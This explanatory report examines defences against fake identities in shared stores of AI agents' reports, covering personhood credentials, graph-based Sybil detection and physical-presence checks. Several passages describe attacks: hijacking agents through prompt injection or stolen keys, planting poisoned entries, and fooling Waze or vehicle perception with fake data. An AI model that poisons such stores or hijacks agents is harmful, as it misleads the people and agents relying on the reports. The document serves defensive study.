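The best-known system is World ID, from World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, which states that it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system. World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. By its own count, it had verified nearly 18 million people, or about 0.2% of the world's population, when it launched AgentKit in March 2026 (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*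 (2026) lists new or expanded integrations with Zoom, Okta, Shopify and others, but notes that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to join. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) describes tools for banks that World launched in October.

### Counting principals instead of agents

AgentKit extends World ID to agents. According to Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, the owner first has a one-time iris scan with a device called the Orb. The owner then registers a cryptocurrency wallet address in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. When the agent visits a participating website, it uses the wallet to prove that it acts for a verified person.

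The system doesn't limit how many agents a person can run, and Quartz reports that owners can register one or many under the same World ID. *World and Coinbase Launch AgentKit to Verify Humans Behind AI Agents* (Morano, 2026) relays World's claim that a few people ran swarms of agents on Moltbook, but World also expects people to have many agents each. Websites can instead limit the total that a person's agents receive. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents with the same owner share one allowance of free searches. Unchained describes a trial in which World offered 500 hats, one per verified person, regardless of how many agents that person had.

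Reid and colleagues recommend the same approach for reputation systems. Their first control against Sybil attacks limits each human principal to one root credential. A second is an identity system that ties every agent to its principal, so that others can see when several agents share one. If a seller has a hundred endorsements that all trace back to the same principal, the reputation system can disregard them. A third control, statistical detection of suspicious clusters, can find fake identities that have already joined.

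The hard part for a shared store is deciding how much a principal's many agents should count. Suppose ten of a delivery company's vans cross Mill Bridge in an hour and report that it is open. Counting their reports as one vote would discard most of what the ten cameras saw, but counting them as ten would let anyone with one credential get ten votes by inventing ten vans. A cap of three votes per credential would be a compromise, but an attacker with 200 credentials could then get 600 votes.

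The company poses another problem because it isn't a person. If the store accepts companies as principals, an attacker can set up shell companies. If it requires a person, one employee's credential has to represent the whole fleet, and someone must replace it when that employee leaves.

### Rented and stolen identities

A personhood credential doesn't show that its holder is honest, or that the person using it is the holder. An attacker who needs 600 identities can look for 600 people willing to rent theirs out. At $20 each, that costs $12,000, far less than the $50,000 gain in the earlier example. Someone who never uses a road-report store loses nothing if it suspends them. The privacy protections also make renting safer for the holder, because they hide the suspension from other websites.

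Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a single credential can unlock unlimited accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. They mainly propose limiting the number of accounts per credential, so that an attacker needs many people instead of a few. Regular re-authentication also helps, because the attacker has to go back to the original holder each time. In the AgentKit steps that Browserbase describes, the biometric check happens only once, so an owner could presumably pass it and then hand over the wallet.

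Making lost credentials easy to recover may also reduce renting and theft, since a buyer will pay less for a credential that the seller could soon reclaim. But Adler and colleagues warn that if replacement is too easy, people may get a second credential while still using the first. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer says that World ID 4.0 adds account recovery and key replacement.

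An attacker can also take over agents whose owners are honest. The Moltbook database contained the access keys of all 1.5 million agents, and Wiz found that anyone who had them could post as any agent on the site. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains, a stolen key works as proof of the agent's identity. Even if Moltbook had verified all 17,000 owners perfectly, a thief with the keys could have posted as any of their agents.

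Replacing stolen keys stops a thief once the owner or the site notices the theft. It does nothing against prompt injection, where the agent keeps its key and posts the false report itself. The *c* in the deterrence condition is therefore the price of the cheapest way to post a false report, whether that is registering an identity, renting one or hijacking an agent. If hijacking an agent costs 50 cents, a $100 registration check won't deter anyone who knows how to hijack one.

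Adler and colleagues argue that one person with one verified account can do much less harm than one person with thousands, and that a service can keep out the people it catches. They don't claim that credentials would end deception. Their argument is good for a store where a false report needs a lot of support to mislead an agent, but weaker for one where a single poisoned entry is enough.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

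Identity checks can also exclude honest participants. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Checks that depend on special equipment exclude anyone who can't reach it, and a hostile government could block the equipment or deny credentials to dissidents.

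Adler and colleagues reply that a well-designed system could be easier to join than existing forms of digital identity, and that services can make credentials optional. Exa lets agents without a credential pay for their searches instead. A store of shared reports could let unverified agents read everything but give their reports less weight.

Even an optional credential puts pressure on people to get it. Adler and colleagues expect users with trustworthy agents to verify them, which would make others more suspicious of unverified agents. They see this as a benefit because it helps expose bad actors, but acknowledge that others may discount what people say if they choose not to verify. If an unverified agent is the only witness to a flood, a store that ignores its report will miss a true warning.

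The privacy protections have limits too. Within a single store, all of a person's reports carry the same pseudonym, so a van that reports road conditions every morning could reveal where its owner lives, even though the credential reveals nothing. Binding agents to their principals can make this worse if every website receives the same identifier. Exa recognises owners by an anonymous number from AgentBook. If other services receive the same number, they could compare records and link a person's agents across the web, which the proposal by Adler and colleagues is meant to prevent.

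World has faced objections of this kind. The Defiant notes criticism of identity systems based on iris scans, and Adler and colleagues mention that some governments restricted the company's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. World's engineer replies that outside developers can now build their own apps for proving identity with World ID, and that this improves privacy and reduces reliance on a single app.

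Only the issuer can create credentials for people who don't exist. Zero-knowledge proofs make this hard to notice, since they show a store only that the signature is valid. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, minimal data storage and a choice of issuers. If one issuer were corrupt, a store could stop accepting its credentials, but that would shut out every honest person who had no credential from another issuer.

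## Can the links between accounts reveal the fake ones?

Links between accounts can reveal the fake ones if the fakes have few links to honest accounts. An attacker can create as many links as it likes among its Sybil identities, but a link to an honest participant, called an attack edge, needs that participant's consent. If a thousand fakes have only three attack edges, those three links form a bottleneck, and several methods find fakes by looking for it. These methods don't require identity checks, but they do require honest participants to be selective about their links, and AI agents may not be.

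### A network of ten agents

Suppose agents A to E are honest and one attacker runs V to Z. Each agent has three links.

- Honest links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E
- Links among the fakes: Z–Y, Z–X, Z–W, Y–X, Y–W, X–V, W–V
- Attack edge: E–V

The two halves are mirror images, so the links alone can't show which half is fake. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, by Levine, Shields and Margolin, describes Cheng and Friedman's proof that an attacker can get equally good scores from any scoring method that uses only the shape of the network, by copying the honest part. The method has to start from at least one account known to be honest.

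Suppose the store's operator has checked A and gives it 810 points of trust. At each step, every agent divides all its trust equally among the three agents it is linked to.

| Step | A | B | C and D, each | E | V | W and X, each | Y and Z, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 270 | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 270 | 180 | 90 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 150 | 210 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
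| 4 | 190 | 180 | 110 | 160 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

After four steps, every honest agent has at least 110 points and no fake has more than 20, because trust can reach the fakes only through the E–V link. If the process continued, trust would keep spreading across that link until all ten agents had 81 points, so the operator has to stop early.

SybilRank works this way. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues designed it for social networks in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. It stops spreading trust after a number of steps proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. Because accounts with many links collect more trust, it then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the accounts by the result.

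The ranking depends on the attack edges staying rare. If the attacker adds two more by persuading C to link to W and D to link to X, the same four steps give the fake accounts W and X 23.6 points per link, compared with 22.7 for the honest agents C and D.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilRank needs an operator who can see the whole network. The earlier *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) lets each participant decide for itself whether to accept a newcomer.

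1. Each participant draws up a random table that pairs every link on which a message can arrive with a link on which it will leave. No two arrivals have the same exit, and the table stays fixed.
2. Each participant sends a message along every one of its links. The message follows the tables for *w* steps, and everyone on this "random route" records the sender's public key.
3. To check a newcomer, a participant looks for places where the newcomer's routes cross its own. It asks the participant at the crossing whether the newcomer's key is on record there.
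4. It accepts the newcomer if at least half of its own routes have such a crossing.

The fixed tables limit how many fakes can be accepted. Suppose E's table sends everything that arrives from V on to C. Every route from the fakes then goes through E to C and continues along the same path. The routes differ only in how many steps they have already taken, and each participant on the path keeps just one key for each number of steps. One attack edge can therefore get at most *w* fakes accepted, and *g* attack edges can get at most *g* × *w* accepted, even if the attacker has created millions.

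The routes must be long enough for two honest participants' routes to cross. In a well-connected network, the position of a random walk hardly depends on its starting point after about log *n* steps. A walk of about √*n* × log *n* steps therefore visits about √*n* participants that are effectively random picks. Two such sets will probably overlap, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday.

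Longer routes are also more likely to reach fake accounts, where the attacker can invent any crossing. A given route from a random honest participant has at most a *gw*/*n* chance of doing so. With 50 attack edges (*g*), 2,000 steps (*w*) and a million participants (*n*), that limit is 10%.

In a simulated network of a million participants, Yu and colleagues needed routes of about 1,900 steps. Even with 2,500 attack edges, 99.8% of honest participants had most of their routes pass only through other honest participants. But each attack edge could admit nearly 2,000 fakes, so about 500 edges could admit as many fakes as there were honest participants.

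*SybilLimit*, the successor by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, cuts this to about ten fakes per attack edge. It replaces the long routes with thousands of short ones, about ten steps each, and records the sender's key only at the last link of each route. A participant accepts a newcomer if one of the participant's routes ends on the same link as one of the newcomer's, and the newcomer's key is recorded there.

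Through each attack edge, an attacker can place at most *w* keys among the honest participants per round of routes, or *rw* keys after *r* rounds. A network with *m* links has 2*m* places where a route can end, because each link has two directions. A participant's own *r* routes therefore match about *r* × *rw*/2*m* of these keys. Since *r* only has to grow in proportion to √*m*, *r*² cancels *m*, and the number of accepted fakes for each attack edge grows only with *w*, which is about log *n*.

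Some routes will still enter the fake part of the network. SybilLimit therefore assigns each accepted newcomer to one of the participant's routes and rejects any newcomer that would push a route's total far above the average. This limits the number of fakes that each of those routes can admit.

If ten fakes get in per attack edge, the attacker needs nearly 100,000 attack edges before the fakes outnumber a million honest participants. Yu and colleagues also prove that methods of this kind can't improve much, because an attacker can always attach a few fakes behind each attack edge without noticeably changing the shape of the network.

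### Limiting votes instead of accounts

A shared store may not need to identify fake accounts if it can limit how many of their votes count. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a system called SumUp that does this. Votes travel along the links between accounts to a trusted collector, and each link can carry only a limited number.

Suppose A collects votes on whether Mill Bridge is open. The other four honest agents vote "open" and the five fakes vote "closed", so a plain count would list the bridge as closed. If each link can carry one vote, only one fake vote can cross the E–V link. But A has three links, so it can't receive all four honest votes.

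SumUp solves this by letting the links near the collector carry more votes. A hands out six tickets, two each to B, C and D. Each keeps one and passes the other to an agent further from A, if there is one. C and D pass theirs to E, which keeps one and sends the other towards V. B has nobody further out, so its spare ticket goes unused. A's links can carry two votes each, and every other link can carry one vote plus one for each ticket that crossed it. The attack edge can now carry two votes, so "open" wins four to two.

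In a large network, SumUp's tickets usually run out before they reach an attack edge, so that edge can carry only one vote. Tran and colleagues added 100 attack edges to copies of the YouTube and Flickr networks. On average, about one fake vote got through per attack edge, and SumUp collected more than 90% of the honest votes when less than 1% of honest users voted. SybilLimit let in about 30 fakes per attack edge on the YouTube network.

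When one of the collector's four links happened to be an attack edge, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector marked the attacker's votes as false, SumUp reduced the capacity of the links that had carried them, and the attacker's next total fell to 97. This correction works only if the collector can find out which votes are false.

Under these methods, an attacker needs links to honest agents as well as fake accounts. Outvoting a thousand honest agents that are right 80% of the time took about 600 fakes. To get that many fake votes counted, an attacker would need about 60 links under SybilLimit, at ten fakes per link, and about 600 under SumUp. To make a $50,000 attack unprofitable, each link would have to cost more than $833 under SybilLimit or $83 under SumUp.

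The false software fix needed only seven identities, so a single attack edge could be enough for SybilLimit to accept them all. With SumUp, the attacker would need about six attack edges for the six false confirmations. Neither method would stop one accepted account from posting a poisoned entry that needs no confirmations.

### Do fake accounts have few honest friends?

The best evidence that links between accounts can reveal the fake ones comes from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the 11 million accounts it had in August 2011. Staff inspected 2,000 accounts at the very bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Samples from higher up suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Checking those 200,000 would take an estimated 570 working hours, while finding as many fakes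 through user reports would take about 10,300.

Above that point, the share of fakes fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%, partly because fakes with many real friends ranked higher. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so we can't tell from the trial what share SybilRank missed. Even at a 90% success rate, the network would suspend 20,000 real users if it acted on the ranking automatically. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking to guide human inspectors.

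However, evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, suggests that fake accounts often don't link to one another. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) studied the network's fakes in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*. According to Cao and colleagues, a sample of 660,000 fakes did not form tight-knit groups, and 70% of the fakes the team detected had no links to other fakes.

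If a fake has no links to other fakes, every link it has is an attack edge. A thousand such accounts with one friend each have a thousand attack edges, so there is no bottleneck to find, and a limit of ten fakes per edge excludes none of them.

The networks' rules may explain part of the difference. People could join Tuenti only by invitation, so a new fake had at least one link, to whoever invited it. The detection methods also differed. SybilRank finds fakes with few honest friends, so its results can't be used to estimate how common fakes with many honest friends are. The Renren team looked at how accounts behaved, which may have made them more likely to find fakes that sent friend requests to many strangers.

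In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, accuracy fell as the number of attack edges grew. They attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts. With 1,500 attack edges, fewer than one for every three fakes, a random honest account outranked a random fake only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later methods try to handle fakes that befriend real users. *Íntegro* (2015) predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times SybilRank's. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a system at Facebook that looks at whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond. It can detect fakes that have sent only a few friend requests, but it depends on real users treating fakes differently from other new accounts.

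### Are honest accounts well connected?

All these methods also assume that honest accounts form one well-connected network. To test this, Yu and colleagues simulated SybilLimit on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors. Routes of 10 to 15 steps were enough, even though people in these networks cluster into communities. However, they had first removed accounts with fewer than five links, which are the most likely to be poorly connected. Cao and colleagues cite later measurements in which random walks took longer than expected to spread through some social networks.

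Communities cause trouble because these methods in effect identify the community around a trusted account and treat every account outside it as suspect. An honest group with few outside links looks the same as a group of fakes, as in the ten-agent network. Cao and colleagues credit this criticism to Viswanath and colleagues. *SoK*, a 2013 review of the field by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, likewise traces these defences to the theory of random walks and from there to community detection. A high score is therefore better evidence that an account is honest than a low score is that it is fake.

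SybilRank deals with communities by starting from trusted accounts in each one. At Tuenti, a standard algorithm found 595 communities. Staff inspected four accounts in each and gave starting trust to those that passed. In simulations with five communities, spreading the trusted accounts across all five worked better than placing them all in one.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of the network can defeat methods that look for a bottleneck. A newcomer with one friend and a fake with one attack edge have the same position in the network. Tuenti avoided some false alarms by postponing judgement on very new accounts, but a store that does this also gives new fakes time to act.

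### Would this work for AI agents?

All of these tests used networks of people or artificial graphs, so the results can't show how well the methods would work on a network of AI agents.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a link. Yu and colleagues meant a strong relationship between people, such as coworkers or relatives, who exchange a secret key outside the network, for instance by telephone. In an agent network, the easiest links to record are messages, replies and upvotes. On Microsoft's test platform, some agents answered a stranger's questions about their principal's private affairs, so a reply from an honest agent may be very easy to get. If most agents answer anyone who writes politely, every fake account can have dozens of links to honest agents (attack edges).

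Indiscriminate replies would also weaken a system like Facebook's. Real users refuse friend requests from fakes more often than requests from other newcomers, so refusals help identify fakes, but an agent that accepts every request never refuses one. One popular agent, such as a directory that replies to everyone, could also connect all the fakes to all its honest users. Before running SybilRank at Tuenti, Cao and colleagues cut the links of accounts with extremely many friends, and an agent store would probably have to do something similar.

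An attacker who hijacks an agent also gains its existing links. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting each participant to about 30 links, partly to contain this damage. Even with that limit, an attacker who takes over ten agents through prompt injection could gain up to 300 attack edges. At ten fakes per edge, that would admit 3,000 fakes, five times the 600 needed to outvote a thousand honest agents.

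Many agents may not last long enough to form useful links. SybilGuard assumes that a typical user stays for about a year, so the network can take days to update its routes after a change. An agent started for one task and shut down ten minutes later would be gone before the update finished.

Company fleets create the opposite problem because their links are stable but too concentrated. Fifty delivery vans that exchange reports with each other but reach other companies only through one shared gateway look like fifty fakes behind one attack edge. The store could start with a trusted van in each fleet, but someone would have to check that van. Tuenti's inspectors could compare a profile photo with the stated age and read the person's posts. An agent's profile has little such information, so an inspector would have to contact the company.

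A more promising approach is to use links between principals. An attacker can't easily copy the relationship between two delivery companies that have traded for years, and all the companies' agents could draw on it. Cao and colleagues similarly suggest that a social network could count only strong relationships. The store would have to learn about these relationships, though. They also might not cover the people whose reports it needs. Levine and colleagues raise this objection to SybilGuard, since a person's friends may have little overlap with the users of a particular application.

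Many honest participants might lack links. Tran and colleagues found that on Digg, a site where users voted on news articles, only about 15% of accounts belonged to the main connected part of the network, though those accounts cast 88% of the votes. Most of the other votes came from accounts that nobody followed, and many of those voters were presumably real people. A private car's agent could also have no links to other participants. If it is the first to reach the flooded bridge, a store that relies on this method will give its warning no weight.

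## Can physical presence show that a witness is real?

Physical presence can show that a witness exists and was near the place it reports on, but the witness can still lie. The first private car to reach a flooded bridge may have no links to other participants, but it is at the bridge. If a network can distinguish that car from a script on a distant server, an attacker has to pay for phones, vehicles or robots instead of just inventing names.

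### A thousand cars on one server

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic from the positions and speeds that drivers' phones send it. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested whether simulated phones could fool it. They worked at night on empty roads and stopped if a real user came near. One simulated phone could place a fake accident anywhere on the map, where it stayed for about 30 minutes. With no other Waze users around, one slow simulated car could make Waze show a traffic jam.

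On busier roads, the fakes would have to outvote real drivers. By sending fast and slow simulated cars past the same spot, Wang and colleagues inferred that Waze calculated the speed of traffic as

(*m* × *v* + *k* × *a*) / (*m* + *k*)

Here *m* is the number of cars in the larger group, *v* is that group's speed, *k* is the number of cars in the smaller group, and *a* is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose five real cars pass at 65 mph while the fakes report 10 mph. Four fakes lower the result to 54 mph, but six lower it to 21 mph, well below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. A plain average would have given 41 and 35 mph. Compared with a plain average, Waze's rule therefore reduced the effect of the fakes when they were a minority but increased it once they were a majority.

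Getting that majority took little computing power or time. A laptop could run only about ten full phone simulations, so the team wrote short scripts that sent the same messages as the app. One server ran 1,000 of these "ghost riders" using 2% of its processor, and another script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. When the team simulated all 1,000 driving at 15 mph along a highway in rural Texas, Waze showed a jam within five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the hour-long test.

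In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert used real phones to make Google Maps show a similar jam. According to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020), Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 second-hand phones through Berlin at walking pace, and the map showed heavy traffic on a main bridge across the Spree. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) adds that each phone had its own SIM card and was navigating with Maps, and that no jam appeared if the cart stopped.

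Every phone in the cart reported its true location and speed, but Google wrongly treated the 99 phones as many separate vehicles. Even a perfect location check would have accepted all of them, so a network that relies on presence also has to determine how many phones are traveling together.

### Linking phones that have met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence against ghost riders that uses the short range of Wi-Fi.

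1. The server picks two phones that report being within about 80 metres of each other.
2. It tells one of them to broadcast a Wi-Fi network with a random name.
3. The other phone scans for networks and sends the server the name it finds.
4. If the name is correct, the server records a link between the two phones. The link gets stronger each time they meet.

In tests on a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the name 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Over time, the links form a network of encounters. An attacker needs a real phone on the road to link with real drivers, so the server can look for ghost riders by running SybilRank on this network, starting from trusted Wi-Fi hotspots in places such as hotels and cafés.

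The team tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. When all the fakes were connected through one real phone, a random user outranked a random fake more than 98% of the time, even if that phone had made 50,000 links. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. If a used phone costs $50, those phones would cost $25,000, not including the cost of driving them around, while the original attack cost as much as one server.

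Smaller groups were harder to detect. With 20 fakes behind one phone, the ranking was right 90% of the time. That many fakes could easily outvote the real drivers on a quiet bridge. The simulated encounters also followed a general statistical pattern, because the team had no suitable records of real drivers' movements.

Relaying may be a more serious weakness. A phone at the roadside could forward each network name it picks up to hundreds of scripts, which would all seem to have been near the passing driver. But the simulations assume that the attacker needs another phone for each account with its own links to real drivers. Weckert's cart would probably pass the test too, since its phones really were near other road users.

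Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings, and in April 2016 a new version of Waze began sending a phone's position only while its owner was driving. It also hid where trips started and ended. These changes made it harder to track individual users with ghost riders, a separate danger the team had found, but didn't stop anyone from creating ghost riders.

### Cars that share what they see

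Connected cars can share more than their position and speed. In collaborative perception, nearby cars combine their sensor data so that each can detect things hidden from its own sensors. Most of these systems use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The cars may share the raw laser points, a neural network's partly processed data (a "feature map"), or a list of detected objects.

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested how one car could alter another car's view of the road by sending it false data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in simulated traffic.

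| What the cars share | Adds a fake car | Erases a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw laser points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

When cars share lists of objects, one liar can easily add a false object but can't remove one that an honest car has listed. The other two methods merge the cars' data before deciding what is there, so false data can hide an object that an honest car has detected.

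The team also ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on recordings from three real cars on a test track. In one scene, a fake vehicle made the software stop for traffic that wasn't there. In another, the attack erased an approaching vehicle, and Apollo reported a collision.

### Why a certified car can still lie

In many designs for vehicle networks, each car signs its messages with a key that an authority has certified. The signature shows that a registered car sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. But someone who controls the car can change the sensor data before the car signs it, so other cars receive a false report with a valid signature.

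Certificates don't always limit a car to one identity either. Cars switch between temporary certified names, called pseudonyms, to prevent tracking. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) warned that a compromised car could request pseudonyms from several providers at once and appear as several vehicles. It could then send multiple false hazard warnings when one alone might not be enough to raise an alarm.

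*Security and Privacy in Vehicular Social Networks* (2020) describes a system in which a central identity provider gives each car a single-use ticket for a given period, which only one pseudonym provider will accept. The identity provider won't issue a second ticket for the same period, so the car can't collect overlapping identities. This stops one car from posing as several, but it doesn't ensure that the car's report is true. *CATS* (2025), a security framework for cooperating vehicles, also treats false information and Sybil identities as separate threats.

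### The value of a second observer

To detect certified cars that send false data, Zhang and colleagues had each car share a simple map that marks the space around it as free, occupied or unknown. If the combined data show a vehicle where an honest car's laser passed through empty space, the system raises an alarm. The system detected 91.5% of attacks overall with a false alarm rate below 3%, although the results for individual types of attack were lower, at 81% to 84%.

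The check needs at least one honest car with a view of the spot. In the simulations, honest cars could see 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres, but each scene had three to five connected cars. If a lone van sent a report from Mill Bridge, there would be no other car to confirm or contradict it. When two cars disagree, it may be unclear which report is false, and a majority vote helps only if most of the cars are honest.

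Such checks must tolerate small disagreements, and later attacks exploited this. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, moved a real vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre at a time. The false position overlaps the true one, so the conflict between the maps is too small to trigger an alarm. But after several shifts, the victim's software predicts that the vehicle is about to change lanes. In a driving simulator, this caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs. Shifting a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs.

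Earlier defences detected at most about 13% of these gradual attacks. The researchers' own defence examines the data around each nearby object separately, because a small change is hard to detect in a comparison of the whole scene. It caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated traffic, but only about half in data from real vehicles, with 5% false alarms.

A more sensitive check can also penalise honest cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, designed roadside objects that cars detect from some directions but not others. One was a hollow structure with parallel panels, which let laser pulses through from one side and reflected them from another. An honest car that failed to detect the object then seemed to be sending false reports. In up to 88% of scenarios, the defence flagged that car or reduced its influence, although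 the attacker had not hacked any vehicle or sent any false messages.

Liu and colleagues had each car mark areas where its own view was doubtful and left those areas out of the trust scores, which reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%. But the sensitivity needed to expose a small lie still makes it easier to frame an honest witness.

A car's own sensors may not be a safe reference either, since an attacker can fool them with lasers. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each combined picture with the one from a moment earlier. Consecutive pictures normally have a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the similarity rarely exceeded 0.3 during the tested attacks. When the similarity drops, the car repeatedly splits the participants into two groups and checks each group's picture.

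If *k* cars send false data, a random group excludes all of them about once in 2ᵏ tries. So if a quarter of the groups pass the check, two cars are probably sending false data, and the suspects are the cars that never appear in a passing group. The method restored object detection to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its pre-attack accuracy. However, it assumes that the first picture is correct, and it may not detect half-metre shifts.

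Researchers were still publishing both attacks and defences in late 2026. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) describes a method for estimating each car's trustworthiness, and *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) presents a new attack.

### Telling robots apart by their radio signals

When robots communicate directly by radio, the receiver can learn something about where the sender is. The signal arrives along several paths, some reflected off walls and other objects, and its strength from each direction forms a profile that depends on the sender's position. If one robot pretends to be five, all five names will have nearly the same profile, because the signals come from the same antenna.

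Gil and colleagues used this effect in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*. *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots (evolved version)* (2023) reports that this kind of evidence can work even if more than half the robots are malicious. Unlike a majority vote, a radio profile doesn't depend on the content of the messages.

But *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that the method's guarantees are only probabilistic, because noise always distorts radio signals. Two honest robots side by side might also look like one robot with two names, and an attacker with five real robots in different places would have five different profiles.

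Equipment is another constraint. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) explains that detailed profiles required bulky systems with several antennas, which small robots can't easily carry. It proposes a robot with one antenna and a few small tags that take turns reflecting incoming signals. Each reflection adds information about the signal's path, which makes up for the missing antennas.

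### Robots that pay to report

Radio profiles can show that two robots are separate, but not that either one's reports are true. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a different defense, in which false reports cost robots tokens. Up to 24 small robots drove around on a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white tiles, which was 25%.

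The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a record they maintained jointly. All of them received some free tokens at the start and more at ever longer intervals. Sending an estimate cost 40 tokens. Once enough estimates had arrived, a program on the blockchain rejected those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the rejected robots had paid. If the program rejected three of 16 estimates, for example, the other 13 robots would share 120 tokens and gain about nine each.

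In the hardest test, nine of the 24 robots (37.5%) always reported that there were no white tiles. A plain average of one report from each robot would have given a white-tile share of about 15.6%, an error of more than nine percentage points. The swarm's median error stayed below 2.2 points, because the faulty robots ran out of tokens and could no longer send estimates. The team ran each test with real robots only five times, but simulations gave similar results. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below three points.

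This works like a deposit, but the program checks each estimate against the group's answer, not the actual floor. A robot that lies only slightly gets its tokens back with a bonus. An honest robot can lose tokens by reporting before it has seen enough of the floor, as two did in one simulated run. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer faulty robots could get around the rules and that the system fails if most robots are faulty.

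The swarm also had a fixed membership. Strobel and colleagues warn that if anyone could add robots, one robot might control several identities. Under the same rules, each false identity would receive free tokens from the swarm, which the attacker could use to pay for false reports.

*A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) describes a market in which robots from competing owners buy and sell information. Earlier systems were proofs of concept, each built for one task and setting, so Zhao and Pacheco propose a general framework that operators could adapt to different tasks.

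### What a software agent lacks

An agent that reports on software libraries or suppliers has no physical presence. Its owner can start another copy for the cost of running it, and no copy has to come near a stranger's phone. The copies send their reports over the internet, so the store receives no radio signal that could show whether two copies are in the same place. Internet addresses are a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues considered using them to check whether a supposed driver was on a mobile network, but an attacker could get around this by sending its traffic through a mobile data plan.

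A software agent may still have a second observer, such as another agent that tries the same fix. But two agents that read the same web page don't see it from different positions, as two cars at a junction can, and a private deal with a supplier may have no other witness.

Paying tokens doesn't require a body, so software agents could do it too. The robots' version worked because the number of robots was fixed and they all measured the same floor. An open store would have to limit free tokens to one allowance per principal, and it would need to compare several independent reports on each question.

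An agent that controls a vehicle may run in a data centre, but the vehicle can still provide some evidence of physical presence. For example, the van whose agent reports Mill Bridge closed has a radio. Before accepting the report, the store could require the van to have recently exchanged a Wi-Fi code with another van or a trusted roadside device near the bridge. That would be good evidence that a van was there at 08:10, but its owner could still have changed "open" to "closed" before the agent sent the report.

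## Can an agent's track record be trusted?

A track record is good evidence only if the ratings come from real, independent participants and concern the same kind of task. It can help show whether the van's owner tends to tell the truth, which the van's presence at the bridge does not. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) considers three threats: participants may give dishonest ratings, start again under a new name, or invent other participants to rate them. No scoring rule prevents all three, but some limit what an attacker can gain.

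### How EigenTrust turns ratings into scores

EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from participants who have good ratings themselves. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where some participants passed off fake files as real ones.

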